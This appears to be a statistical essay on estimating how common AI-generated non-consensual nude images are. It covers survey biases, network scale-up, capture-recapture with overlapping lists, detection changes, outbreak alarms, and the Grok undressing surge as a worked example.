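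Save the Children's press release *One in 5 young people in Spain report being victims of AI* (July 2025) announced that one in five young people had had AI-made nude images of them shared before they turned 18. The figure comes from an online questionnaire, described in Burriel's *Redes que atrapan* (2025), that 1,008 people aged 18 to 21 completed in spring 2025. Women made up 77% of respondents and students 98%. Burriel states that the sample isn't statistically representative, but the press release omits this. The surplus of women hardly matters, since about 21% of women and 18% of men reported this kind of abuse. Who chose to answer a questionnaire about online sexual exploitation matters more, and Burriel doesn't explain how the participants were recruited.

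Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 through an online panel. They set quotas for age, sex and place of residence, and weighted the answers to match the population. They sent 39,196 invitations, and fewer than 5% of those invited ended up in the sample. Weighting can correct for having too few boys from Queensland, for example, but not for some people being less willing than others to answer questions about abuse.

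UNICEF and two partners run the largest survey as part of a joint project. In each country, they interview about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 from a nationally representative sample of households. In February 2026, UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had been victims of sexual deepfakes in a year, including up to 1 in 25 children in some of those countries. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives a total of over 1.1 million, which is smaller because it covers only nine countries.

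| Survey | Period asked about | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burriel, Spain | Before age 18 | Whether someone shared AI-made images showing the respondent naked, without consent | 20.0% |
| Cubitt and colleagues, Australia | Before age 18 | Whether anyone used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without consent; then "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?" | 6.4%, of whom 26% said AI was involved |
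| UNICEF Innocenti, nine countries | Past year | "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me" | Over 1.1 million children |

Comparing these results requires a common denominator. In Australia, 26% of 6.4% is 1.7% of all respondents. UNICEF Innocenti's country figures imply that the nine countries have about 59 million internet-using children, so 1.1 million is about 1.9% of them.

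The Spanish figure is about twelve times the Australian one, although both cover sharing at any time in childhood. The Australian question was also broader, since respondents could count any use of AI, including a chatbot. The two countries may really differ, but recruitment and false answers more likely explain most of the gap. About a fifth of the Spanish respondents were 21, so they had turned 18 by spring 2022, before most of today's image generators existed.

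Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved, but fewer boys than girls were victims. About 1.9% of all boys surveyed and 1.5% of all girls reported image sharing that involved AI. That is roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding sexual requests from adults raises the shares to 2.8% and 1.7%, but the difference could still be due to chance.

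### Victims who never find out

Victim surveys miss any fake nude that the maker keeps private or shares only with strangers. Some victims do find out but don't tell the interviewer. Leaving false answers aside for now,

share who say yes = true share × share of victims who know × share of those who say so

If 5% of pupils are victims, 40% of victims know that they are, and 70% of those who know say so in a survey, the measured rate will be 1.4%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured what share of victims know.

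Some of the researchers' choices lower the figure further. Cubitt and colleagues counted "I don't know" and "Prefer not to say" as no AI involvement, to avoid overstating it. This is defensible if readers treat the result as a lower estimate.

Willingness to talk about abuse varies widely between countries. The share of children who reported at least one of seven forms of online sexual abuse ranged from 4% in Armenia to 43% in the Philippines. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries by these figures, partly because stigma and awareness affect the answers. Some of the young people in its separate in-depth interviews had never told anyone before.

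Surveys can also show how many cases hotlines miss. UNICEF Innocenti found that victims reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline. If that also held for fake nudes, a count from those sources would have to be multiplied by more than 100 to estimate the total. In Australia, about 9% of victims told an authority, which implies a multiplier of about 11. Part of the difference arises because the Australian list of authorities includes teachers and doctors, but a multiplier from one country could still be much too high or too low in another.

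### False answers

If 0.1% of people are victims and all of them say so, but 1% of the others wrongly say they are victims, a survey of 100,000 people would get 100 true positive answers and 999 false ones. Over nine in ten positive answers would be false, and the estimated prevalence would be 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Detectors for rare misuse have the same problem. At a true prevalence of 2%, a third of the positive answers would be false, and at 20% only 4% would be.

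If 2% of respondents click at random on a yes-or-no question, half of them click yes, which adds about 1 percentage point to the estimate. UNICEF Innocenti offered five answers from "never" to "very often" and counted all but "never" as yes, so random answers from 2% of the children would add 1.6 points. Random answers are probably rarer in household interviews than in online panels, but Cubitt and colleagues chose an online questionnaire because people feel they have more privacy without an interviewer.

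People also misunderstand questions. In the Spanish survey, 20.0% said that someone had shared AI-made nudes of them, but only 16.3% said that someone had made any. An image has to be made before it can be shared, so at least about 37 of the 1,008 respondents gave inconsistent answers. Some may have known that an image was circulating but said no to the question about making one because they didn't know who had made it. Even so, when close to 4% of a sample gives inconsistent answers, a prevalence of 1% or 2% from the same questionnaire would mean very little.

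Large populations magnify the problem. Each child in the Pakistani sample represents about 24,000 internet-using children, so five mistaken answers would add 120,000 victims to the total.

To estimate how often people wrongly answer yes, a survey can include a question whose true answer must be no, such as whether the respondent has used an app that the researchers invented. If 20 out of 2,000 people say yes, the false-answer rate is about 1%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct the estimate for it. This assumes that people wrongly say yes to questions about the invented app and about fake nudes equally often, which they may not. Follow-up questions also help, because someone who clicked yes by accident may notice when asked for details. Cubitt and colleagues asked victims how often the abuse happened, at what age it began and on which platform. They also removed 16 people whose answers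 failed quality checks.

### Asking people what they have done

In the Australian survey, 1.7% of respondents had used AI to generate pornographic content and 8.8% had used it to modify images of someone else. Neither figure measures misuse, because the first may include pictures of invented people and the second includes harmless edits, such as adding a hat to a friend's photo. A better question would ask whether respondents had made nude pictures of a real person without that person's consent, but anyone who truthfully answered yes could be confessing to a crime.

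Randomised response protects respondents by scrambling their answers, while a list experiment asks them how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher splits the sample at random into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to write a birthday message". The other half sees the same four plus "I have used AI to make a nude picture of someone I know".

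Here are some invented results:

| | People | Statements shown | Total reported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1,000 | 4 | 1,800 | 1.80 |
| Second half | 1,000 | 5 | 1,830 | 1.83 |

The halves should be alike apart from the fifth statement, so the difference of 0.03 means that about 3% have made such a picture.

Unfortunately, the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If individual totals have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

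1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.088

or almost 9 percentage points. The estimate is 3%, give or take 9. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of 0.7 points. Bringing the list experiment's margin down to 1 point would take about 154,000 people, compared with about 1,100 for the direct question. Choosing harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person reduces the variation, but halving the standard deviation would still leave a sample of 38,000.

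The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because a total of five reveals that the sensitive one does. Careless answers can also inflate the estimate. People who pick a total at random average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, so if 2% of each half do this, the estimate rises by one percentage point. Adding a fifth statement to the shorter list, one that is false for everyone, would fix this. Making fake nudes is probably so rare that a list experiment is rarely worth the money, except to check whether a direct question misses a very large share of the people who do it.

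### Asking about acquaintances

Researchers can avoid confessions altogether by asking people about others. This is the network scale-up method:

hidden group = (members known / total acquaintances) × population

Suppose 2,000 respondents have 300 acquaintances each, or 600,000 in total, and they report 90 people who make fake nudes. In a country of 50 million, the estimated number of such people is 90 / 600,000 × 50 million = 7,500. It doesn't matter if two respondents report the same person, because that person is also counted twice among the acquaintances.

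Few people know how many acquaintances they have, so researchers estimate the number using groups of known size. For *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator*, Habecker, Dombrowski and Khan (2015) asked people in Nebraska how many people they knew with each of twelve first names and in each of six professions. If such groups together make up 1% of the population and someone knows three members, that person has about 300 acquaintances.

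The results depend on what "knowing" someone means and on how the answers are averaged. *Population Size Estimation of People Who Use Illicit Drugs and Alcohol* gives an average of 308 acquaintances in Iran, counting anyone the respondent has had personal contact with in the last two years. In *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV*, Jing, Qu and colleagues (2014) got 137 in the Chinese city of Taiyuan, counting only people in the urban district and contact in the past year. When Habecker and colleagues averaged the same Nebraska answers differently, their estimate of recent arrivals from other states rose from about 12,000 to 76,000.

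For rare behaviour, the method has one big advantage over direct questions. In the illustration, misusers are 0.015% of the population, so a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none, and 20 false answers would swamp the result. If 20 respondents each wrongly report one acquaintance, they account for 20 of the 90 reports, which is bad but not fatal. (A single joker who writes "50" is another matter.)

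Habecker and colleagues list three assumptions: people are equally likely to know a member of the group being counted, they know which of their acquaintances are members, and they remember all of those members. The first assumption fails if schoolboys make many of the images and the survey covers only adults. The second is the most serious problem for estimating misuse. If acquaintances learn of the behaviour only a fifth of the time, the true figure in the illustration is 7,500 / 0.2 = 37,500.

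The Australian survey suggests that friends may know little about each other's abuse. About 2.2% of respondents said they had experienced online sexual abuse involving AI, and 2.5% said a friend had. If everyone had five close friends and abuse were randomly distributed, about 10% should have an affected friend. Cases cluster in friendship groups, which lowers the expected figure somewhat. Victims not telling their friends probably explains much of the remaining gap, though respondents falsely reporting that they had been abused would produce the same gap. The people who make the images presumably have even more reason not to tell their friends.

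The generalised version of the method measures this secrecy instead of guessing it. Researchers ask members of the hidden group how many of their acquaintances know they belong to it, and correct for members having more or fewer acquaintances than other people. Jing and colleagues used this version to estimate the number of men who have sex with men in Taiyuan, where stigma keeps the group hidden. The basic method gave an estimate of 1,367. Interviews with 319 members of the group indicated that only 4.8% of their acquaintances knew, and the corrected estimate was 26,870.

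Jing and colleagues give a range of 23,556 to 30,184, but that range assumes the 4.8% is exact. Their range for that figure is 0% to 10.2%. At 10.2% the estimate would be about 12,600, and at 0% it would have no upper limit. This is discouraging for anyone estimating how many people make fake nudes, because the better those people hide, the more the estimate depends on a small percentage that is hard to measure.

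### The tenfold gap in Curitiba

According to Jing and colleagues, Salganik and others used both generalised scale-up and the multiplier method to estimate the number of heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil. The scale-up estimate was about ten times as large as the multiplier estimate. No true count existed, so either estimate could have been wrong, and Salganik's team called for more comparisons.

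Jing and colleagues mainly blame the multiplier estimate. Upper-middle-class users were less likely than others both to attend public treatment programmes and to take part in the survey of users. The survey therefore overstated the share of users in treatment, which makes a multiplier estimate too low.

As further evidence, they reviewed multiplier studies of men who have sex with men in 13 Chinese cities. The median estimate was 0.49% of adult men, compared with a national estimate of 2% to 4% for urban areas and their own scale-up estimate of 2.9% for Taiyuan. This supports their explanation, but not strongly. The national estimate relied partly on expert opinion, and the range around the Taiyuan figure should be far wider. The multiplier estimates also ranged from 0.07% to 6.9%, so the method doesn't always give low results.

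An estimate of AI misuse could go wrong in the same way as the Curitiba multiplier. Suppose researchers recruit users of nudify tools through a public chat channel and ask whether they use a particular site that advertises there. People who run a model privately would be missing from both the survey and the site's records, so even a careful count would give too low a total.

### Recruiting through the community

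Both methods need interviews with members of the hidden group. Health researchers often find them through respondent-driven sampling, as the Curitiba team did to survey drug users. The researchers start with a few members, pay each for an interview, and give them numbered coupons to pass on to others in the group. Recruits get coupons too. *Assessing the HIV-1 Epidemic in Brazilian Drug Users* describes a study that reached 3,487 heavy drug users in ten cities this way.

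Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give them less weight. Someone with 20 contacts in the group counts a quarter as much as someone with five. Khan, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *One-step estimation of networked population size* that, under certain conditions, the mix of people in the sample eventually stabilises. The standard calculations assume that people pass coupons to their contacts at random and report their number of contacts accurately. The contacts must also form one connected network, or the coupons will never reach some members.

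Online abuse communities mostly don't meet these conditions. Customers of a nudify site have no reason to know one another, and someone who makes images at home may have no contacts at all. In a chat channel with 10,000 members, it is unclear whether each member has 10,000 contacts or none. One person can collect several payments under different names, and closed groups may have no links to each other. Members would also suspect that the coupon came from the police. An interviewer who heard about CSAM might have to report it.

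The method might work in a small forum whose members talk to each other regularly, but the results would apply only to that forum. The group most like the drug users of Curitiba is probably pupils who know each other in person and swap fake nudes of classmates, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers pay them to recruit their friends.

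## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists that organisations already keep to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on people who know about a case and will tell an interviewer. Biologists estimate fish populations this way by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea back to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661.

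In this illustration, a hotline has a list of 400 different abusive AI-made images that circulated in March, and a platform has a list of 300 that it removed that month. Sixty images are on both lists. The hotline therefore has 60 of the platform's 300 images, or 20%. If it also has 20% of all the abusive images in circulation, there are 2,000 of them:

total = first list × second list / overlap = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

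This is the multiplier method with a second list in place of the survey. The two lists contain 640 different images (340 only on the hotline's, 240 only on the platform's and 60 on both). An estimated 1,360 more are on neither list, which brings the total to about 2,000. The 95% range for that total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400, counting only error due to chance.

The formula rests on four assumptions:

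- The population is closed, so no images appear or disappear during the period.
- The organisations match copies of the same image correctly.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change an image's chance of being on the other.
- Every image has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

### What two lists cannot reveal

The odds ratio measures dependence between the lists. A value of 3 means that being on one list triples the odds of being on the other:

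odds ratio = (on both × on neither) / (hotline only × platform only)

Rearranging this gives the number of unseen images:

on neither = odds ratio × 340 × 240 / 60 = odds ratio × 1,360

| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 | about 1,300 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 1,360 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 4,080 | about 4,700 |

The organisations would see the same 340, 240 and 60 images in every row. They have three counts but four unknowns: the total, the share of images on each of the two lists, and the odds ratio. Longer lists would reduce the chance error but wouldn't show which row is correct.

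A third list can help. Suppose researchers search a random sample of public posts and find 472 abusive images. Of these, 6 are on both of the other lists, 34 only on the hotline's, 24 only on the platform's and 408 on neither. Among these 472, the researchers can see how many images both organisations missed, so they can calculate the odds ratio:

6 × 408 / (34 × 24) = 3

Of the images that the researchers didn't find, 306 are on the hotline's list alone, 216 are on the platform's alone and 54 are on both. If the odds ratio is also 3 among these images, the number on none of the three lists is 3 × 306 × 216 / 54 = 3,672. Adding the 1,048 images on at least one list gives a total of 4,720.

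Log-linear models extend this to any number of lists. For each combination of lists, the model is

log(expected count) = μ + a term for each list + a term for each pair of lists + terms for larger groups

and the expected number of cases on no list is e^μ. Each pair term is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Three lists give seven counts, but the full model has eight terms, so the analyst has to leave one out. The usual choice is the three-way term, which means assuming that the odds ratio between two lists is the same on and off the third. Binette and Steorts emphasise that no data can test this assumption. Adding lists doesn't remove the problem, since five lists give 31 counts for 32 terms.

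Analysts often leave out pair terms too. In the illustration, a model with all three pair terms gives an estimate of 4,720, with a 95% range of roughly 2,400 to 11,000. If the analyst assumes that the researchers' list is independent of the other two, the estimate stays the same but the range narrows to about 3,700 to 5,700. That assumption is reasonable if the researchers sampled at random, but otherwise the narrower range makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

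### Going through the assumptions for AI images

An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy usually has nearly the same hash as the original. Software treats two pictures as the same if their perceptual hashes differ by less than a chosen threshold. Cropping, mirroring or adding text can change a copy's hash by more than that threshold.

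Xu and colleagues point out that missed matches make the estimate too high and false matches make it too low. If software misses 20 of the 60 shared images, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If it instead adds 20 false matches, the estimate falls to 1,500. Staff should therefore check a sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold. They also need a rule for whether to count AI-made variations as one case or many, because one prompt can produce dozens of nearly identical pictures.

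Lists of images are rarely independent, because platforms pass cases to hotlines. These referrals increase the overlap, which makes the two-list estimate too low. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) find the same bias whenever one capture makes the next more likely. Suppose the platform had sent the hotline 40 of the 60 shared images. Without those 40, the lists contain 360 and 260 images with an overlap of 20, which gives an estimate of 4,680. Adding the 40 back makes 4,720, the same as with an odds ratio of 3. This correction works only if the hotline recorded where each image came from and the platform didn't choose unusual images to refer.

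Removals can have the opposite effect. If the platform deletes images within minutes, few people have time to report them to the hotline. If that cut the overlap to 30, the estimate would double to 4,000.

Schaller, Titman and McCrea (2026) model both effects in *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data*. In their model, each case starts on no list and joins one list at a time, at a rate that can depend on the lists it is already on. Cases that join certain lists leave the population. For example, a stroke patient recorded on a death certificate won't later appear in a doctor's records. In the researchers' simulations, ignoring such a list biased the estimates. They also model lists that cases join in a fixed order, using records of drug users in the City of London, who can't leave treatment without first entering it.

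The assumption of equal chances is probably the least realistic. Suppose that 500 of 2,000 images are on public pages and the other 1,500 are in private channels, and that each organisation finds half of the public images but only 5% of the private ones. Each list then contains about 325 images, the overlap is about 129, and the estimate is 820. Binette and Steorts prove that two lists always underestimate the total when the same cases are harder for both organisations to find. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too low or too high. In one of their examples, a third list reduced the error considerably, but adding three more hardly helped, and even fairly modest differences between cases left the estimate at about half the true total.

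An image that its maker never shares cannot appear on either list. The estimate of 2,000 therefore covers only images that circulate, and excludes those shared only in closed groups that neither organisation can see.

Finally, the population of images isn't closed, since people keep posting new ones and deleting old ones. If the hotline's list came from January and the platform's from June, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high. Both organisations should use the same short period, although *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) describes ways to use lists whose periods or regions only partly overlap. The statistician Bernard Silverman's web page *Modern Slavery Research* describes ongoing work on the similar problem of estimating the number of devices behind reports of online child sexual exploitation when their IP addresses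 drop in and out of use.

### Counting an overlap without exchanging lists

Often the overlap is the only number missing, as with the AI-made files that NCMEC's staff and reporting companies labelled separately. Organisations may be unable to share their lists for legal or privacy reasons, but they can count the overlap without doing so:

1. Both organisations turn each image's hash into a number using the same rule.
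2. The hotline raises each of its numbers to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. It sends these scrambled values to the platform.
3. The platform scrambles them again with its own secret power, shuffles them and returns them. It also sends its own numbers, scrambled once.
4. The hotline scrambles the platform's numbers a second time and counts how many values appear in both sets.

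The order of the two powers makes no difference, so an image on both lists gets the same final value. For example, take the number 5, the prime 23 and the secret powers 3 and 7. Applying 3 first gives 10 and then 14, while applying 7 first gives 17 and then 14. With a very large prime, nobody can realistically work backwards to the original number. The hotline learns how many images match but not which ones, because the platform shuffled the values it returned.

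The method needs exact matches, because two hashes that differ slightly produce unrelated scrambled values. The organisations could first give all known variants of an image the same code, or let a trusted third party compare the hashes. Like secret sharing, the method also depends on honest inputs. An organisation that enters only one image can learn from the count whether the other organisation has it.

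For lists of people, Khan and colleagues describe a simpler code based on phone numbers. It records only whether each digit is odd or even, and whether it is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Seven digits give 16,384 possible codes, so lists of 400 and 300 people would have about seven false matches.

### The dispute over modern slavery in Britain

In 2014, the British government published an estimate that 10,000 to 13,000 people had been potential victims of modern slavery in the UK the year before. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) explained in *Modern slavery in the UK* how they had used capture-recapture to produce it. Police, charities, local authorities and others had listed 2,744 people, fewer than a tenth of them on more than one list. The estimate was part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

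In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) reject capture-recapture with several lists, also called multiple systems estimation, for this purpose. Bales and colleagues had added pair terms one at a time and kept only the statistically significant ones, but their range did not account for that selection. Whitehead and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 simulated datasets with a known number of unseen victims. Its 95% ranges contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Keeping all the pair terms raised this to 94.4%, but gave a range of 6,155 to 20,761 on the real data.

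They also object to leaving out three-way terms. When they started with all the two-way and three-way terms and dropped the least useful, the estimate was 5,552 instead of 11,313, and the two 95% ranges didn't overlap. They see no real basis for preferring one procedure to the other. They suggest tracking the number of known victims instead and allowing for any known changes in detection.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in a reply titled *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Silverman had himself reported in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that results could be unstable. Merging the two smallest of six Dutch lists raised the estimate for the Netherlands from about 60,000 victims to 146,000. For the UK, though, his new method gave a range of about 11,000 to 14,000, close to the original estimate.

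The best evidence for the method comes from Binette and Steorts, who tested it against known totals. For example, 94 people were on the British local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on other lists. They set the local authorities' list aside and used the overlaps among the other lists for those 40 people to estimate the total of 94. In similar tests with British, Dutch and Australian lists, the 95% ranges from one log-linear method contained the known total 90% of the time. These tests were easier than the real task because everyone in them was on at least one list, and victims whom no agency meets may be quite different.

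The problem with model selection can be fixed, at least in principle. Binette and Steorts used ranges that allow for it, and *Bootstrapping multiple systems estimates to account for model selection* (2023) also addresses it. But the ranges can still be fragile. A very small change in one setting moved the upper end of the British range from 15,000 to 30,000. The three-way terms have no such fix, because the lists contain too little information about them.

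The critics' alternative, like any raw count, doesn't show why the number changes. According to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), the official referral system recorded 552 potential victims in 2009 and 19,125 in 2024, a rise that could reflect more victims, better detection or both. The review recommends a new capture-recapture estimate every three years. (Its authors work at the Rights Lab in Nottingham, which was also Silverman's affiliation in 2019.) But the Home Office currently merges repeat referrals of the same person into one record without keeping all the sources, which destroys the overlap data the method needs.

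### Counting the actions that AI agents' logs missed

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. An investigator would start with an agent's logs, but logs can lose records. The true number of actions was known in this experiment, which is almost never the case for misuse.

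Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with about 330 actions per run, while a separate ledger counted every action. The estimate used three sources: the programs' own activity logs, the receiving servers' access logs, and the final state of the system, including any messages sent. In each of the 300 main runs, Theodoro shut down the components that forwarded the two logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The final state didn't show actions the agent later undid or overwrote. On average, 6.8% of actions were in none of the three sources.

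The estimate combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the second. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was low on battery. In the remaining 277 runs, the 95% range contained the true count 269 times, and the typical error was about four actions. That met the target set in advance, but if the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 out of 300 and the target is not clearly met. When the estimate used only the two logs, the range contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs had lost records in the same outage.

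Four other studies, mostly with simulated losses, showed how the method fails. Theodoro drew six conditions from all five studies. The percentages below are the share of 95% ranges that contained the true count when a condition didn't hold.

| Condition | Result when it didn't hold | Similar problem with image lists |
|---|---|---|
| No complete counter is available | No estimate needed | A company can simply count its own model's outputs |
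| Records match exactly | 40% in one setting | Edited copies have different hashes |
| At least two logs itemise every type of action, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% with unitemised actions, 34% to 61% with lost batches | A company reports a whole gallery as one case |
| One source is of a different kind | 4% | Two hotlines rely on the same platform's reports |
| Actions missing from both logs are as visible to that other source as the rest | 19% | Images in private channels are missing from every list |
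| The range allows for losses in blocks | 56% | Moderators delete hundreds of images together |

In the 19% case, the ranges were barely wider than when the method worked, so an analyst would have had no warning. Theodoro therefore advises checking the conditions by examining how the system records actions. An organisation with lists of images would similarly need to find out how each case got onto each list.

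The main result comes from a single experimental setup in which nobody tried to hide anything. In half of the 277 runs, the odds ratio that would have given the right count was between 0.83 and 1.29, so the lists were close to independent. Lists of abusive images are unlikely to be that close to independent, since platforms refer cases and offenders try to avoid detection.

### When to publish an estimate, a lower bound or nothing

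An organisation should publish an estimate only if it has at least three lists, one of them collected independently of the others, and a manual check has found few matching errors. As a rule of thumb, the estimates from all reasonable models should also be within a factor of about two of each other. The published range should cover all of these estimates, and the organisation should state that it excludes images that never circulated.

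If the dependence between the lists is unknown, it is safer to publish a lower bound. In the illustration, this is 640, the number of different images on the first two lists. If the organisation has good evidence that dependence is positive, for example because of referrals, and that removals have little effect, it can use the bottom of the two-list range, about 1,600, as the lower bound. If nobody has checked the matching, even 640 could be too high, because an image on both lists is counted twice when the match is missed. The longer list alone then gives a lower bound of 400, provided it contains no duplicates.

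The organisation should publish nothing until someone has checked whether the items on the lists are really cases. Almost all of Amazon's unreviewed training-data reports, for example, were wrong, so their total would have been far too high even as a lower bound.

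## Telling a real trend from a change in detection

An organisation that can't estimate how many cases exist may still be able to tell whether they are increasing. According to the CDC's guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, this only requires the share of cases it detects to stay reasonably constant.

Suppose a hotline's reports double in a year, while the share of cases it detects rises from 10% to 25%. Misuse has then fallen by a fifth:

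change in true cases = change in recorded cases / change in ascertainment = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

The CDC lists greater awareness, new tests and new surveillance methods as common reasons why case detection changes. Investigators who suspect an outbreak often begin by looking for such changes.

### Checks to make before believing a trend

In this illustration, a regulator collects counts of abusive AI-made images from several platforms. The total rises by 140% between January and July.

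| What the regulator compares | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images reported | 1,000 | 2,400 | +140% |
| Images from platforms that reported in both months | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| The same platforms, old classifier in both months | 1,000 | 1,250 | +25% |
| The same platforms, new classifier in both months | 1,600 | 2,000 | +25% |
| New classifier, per million uploads | 160 | 167 | +4% |
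| Abusive images made without AI, per million uploads | 500 | 520 | +4% |

The second row uses a fixed panel of sources, which leaves out two platforms that began reporting in April. The panel also leaves out services that opened after January, so the regulator should count those separately.

The platforms changed classifiers in May. Running the old classifier on July's uploads allows a fair comparison with the months before the change, provided someone kept a copy. A company can update or withdraw a model it hosts, so a downloaded model is safer for long series. Even an unchanged classifier can start to miss more cases when people make new kinds of images, so reviewers should check a random sample by hand each month.

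A platform can also rescore January's uploads with the new classifier. If the new classifier shows a much larger rise from January to July than the old one does, the old one is probably missing something new. The platform has to save the sample in January, because moderators will have deleted many of the abusive images by July. Where the law forbids keeping those images, the platform can run both classifiers side by side for a month before it switches.

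Uploads grew from 10 million to 12 million, which explains most of the remaining rise. The CDC advises using the same source for the denominator throughout.

The last row is a comparison series that the suspected cause should not affect. Better image generators can't explain a rise in abusive images made without AI. Both rates rose by 4%, so the more likely explanation is something that affects all reports, such as extra moderators. This check works only if the change in detection affects both series about equally.

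### Cases that have not arrived yet

The most recent month nearly always looks too low, because victims need time to find an image and report it. Suppose 300 cases from last month have reached a hotline so far, and in the past 60% of a month's cases had arrived by this point. The estimated total is

300 / 0.60 = 500

Epidemiologists use nowcasting to correct for reporting delays, estimating a month's eventual total from the cases reported so far. If 300 cases have been reported for the latest month, and 60% of a month's cases are usually reported by this point, the total will probably be about 500. If the month before had 450 cases, then cases probably rose by 11%, although comparing 450 with the raw 300 would suggest they fell by a third. But if the share reported by this point has varied between 50% and 70%, the total could be anywhere from about 430 to 600.

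If reporting speed changes, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose the hotline has just opened an online form and 75% of cases now arrive by this point. The true total is then 400, and the hotline would announce a rise from 450 to 500 in a month when cases fell. If staff shortages meant that only 50% of cases had arrived, the true total would be 600 and the estimate of 500 would be too low.

The hotline can spot such a change if it records when each incident happened as well as when the report came in. It can then calculate what share of the reports that arrived within four weeks of an incident came in the first week. If that share was 50% for a year and is now 65%, reports are arriving faster and the old 60% figure no longer applies.

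### Setting an alarm

An outbreak alarm compares each new count with the number expected from past data:

alarm if count > expected count + k × standard deviation

If ordinary daily counts follow a bell curve, k = 2 gives about eight false alarms a year and k = 3 gives about one every two years. A team watching 50 kinds of misuse at k = 3 would investigate about 25 false alarms a year. A higher k leaves fewer false alarms to investigate but delays the detection of real increases.

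The choice of k matters little when a surge is as large as the one in Grok's image posts. By Conger and colleagues' totals, Grok posted about 34,600 images a day in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and about 489,000 a day in the next nine. If the earlier daily counts had a standard deviation of 5,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, the thresholds would be 44,600 for k = 2 and 49,600 for k = 3. The daily average during the surge was about ten times either threshold.

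But people had begun asking Grok to undress women before that. Reporters at The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for such requests and found that the first recent one Grok had fulfilled was from 17 December. They found more from 27 December, and hundreds by 30 December. Even 3,000 extra requests a day would not have pushed total image volume over either threshold.

An alarm for this kind of request alone could have gone off days earlier. Suppose X normally received two a day (nobody has published the real figure). An alarm set at five a day would go off falsely about once every 19 days, and one set at eight about once every two and a half years. The higher threshold would delay detection by about a day and a half if requests doubled every two days, but by about three weeks if they doubled every month.

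Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that an unusual count is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish an outbreak. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. If many users had made similar pictures of themselves, they would have set off the same volume alarm as misuse, so someone has to look at a sample of the images.

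Buehler and colleagues measure timeliness from exposure to intervention. AI Forensics published its first analysis on 5 January. On 7 January, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an outside researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. X introduced its first restriction around 9 January. X could see its own image counts from the start, so better detection would probably have saved less time than a quicker decision.

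After a surge, known outbreaks should be left out of the baseline used to set the expected count. An average over all 18 days would be about 262,000 images a day, so a second surge to 200,000 a day would look lower than expected, even though it would be almost six times the normal count before the first surge.

### Measuring the effect of a restriction

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a law or rule with what the earlier trend predicted. The usual model is

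count in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − T)

T is the month the rule takes effect, and "after" is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. b is the earlier trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

For example, reports rise by 10 a month, from 100 in month 1 to 210 in month 12. A law takes effect in month 13, and in month 18 there are 240 reports. That is more than before the law, but 11% lower than the 270 expected from the earlier trend.

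The model can't separate the law's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. It also assumes that the share of cases detected stays constant, and a law can easily change that share. If a law makes platforms open a complaints channel, reports may rise while abuse falls.

Researchers could next use the method to study the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle. They will need monthly figures from well before that date. Visits from outside the EU to nudify sites could be the comparison series, although Europeans who switch to foreign VPN servers would be counted there instead of in the EU series.

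### What happened after X's restrictions

X first limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), this applied to subscribers too.

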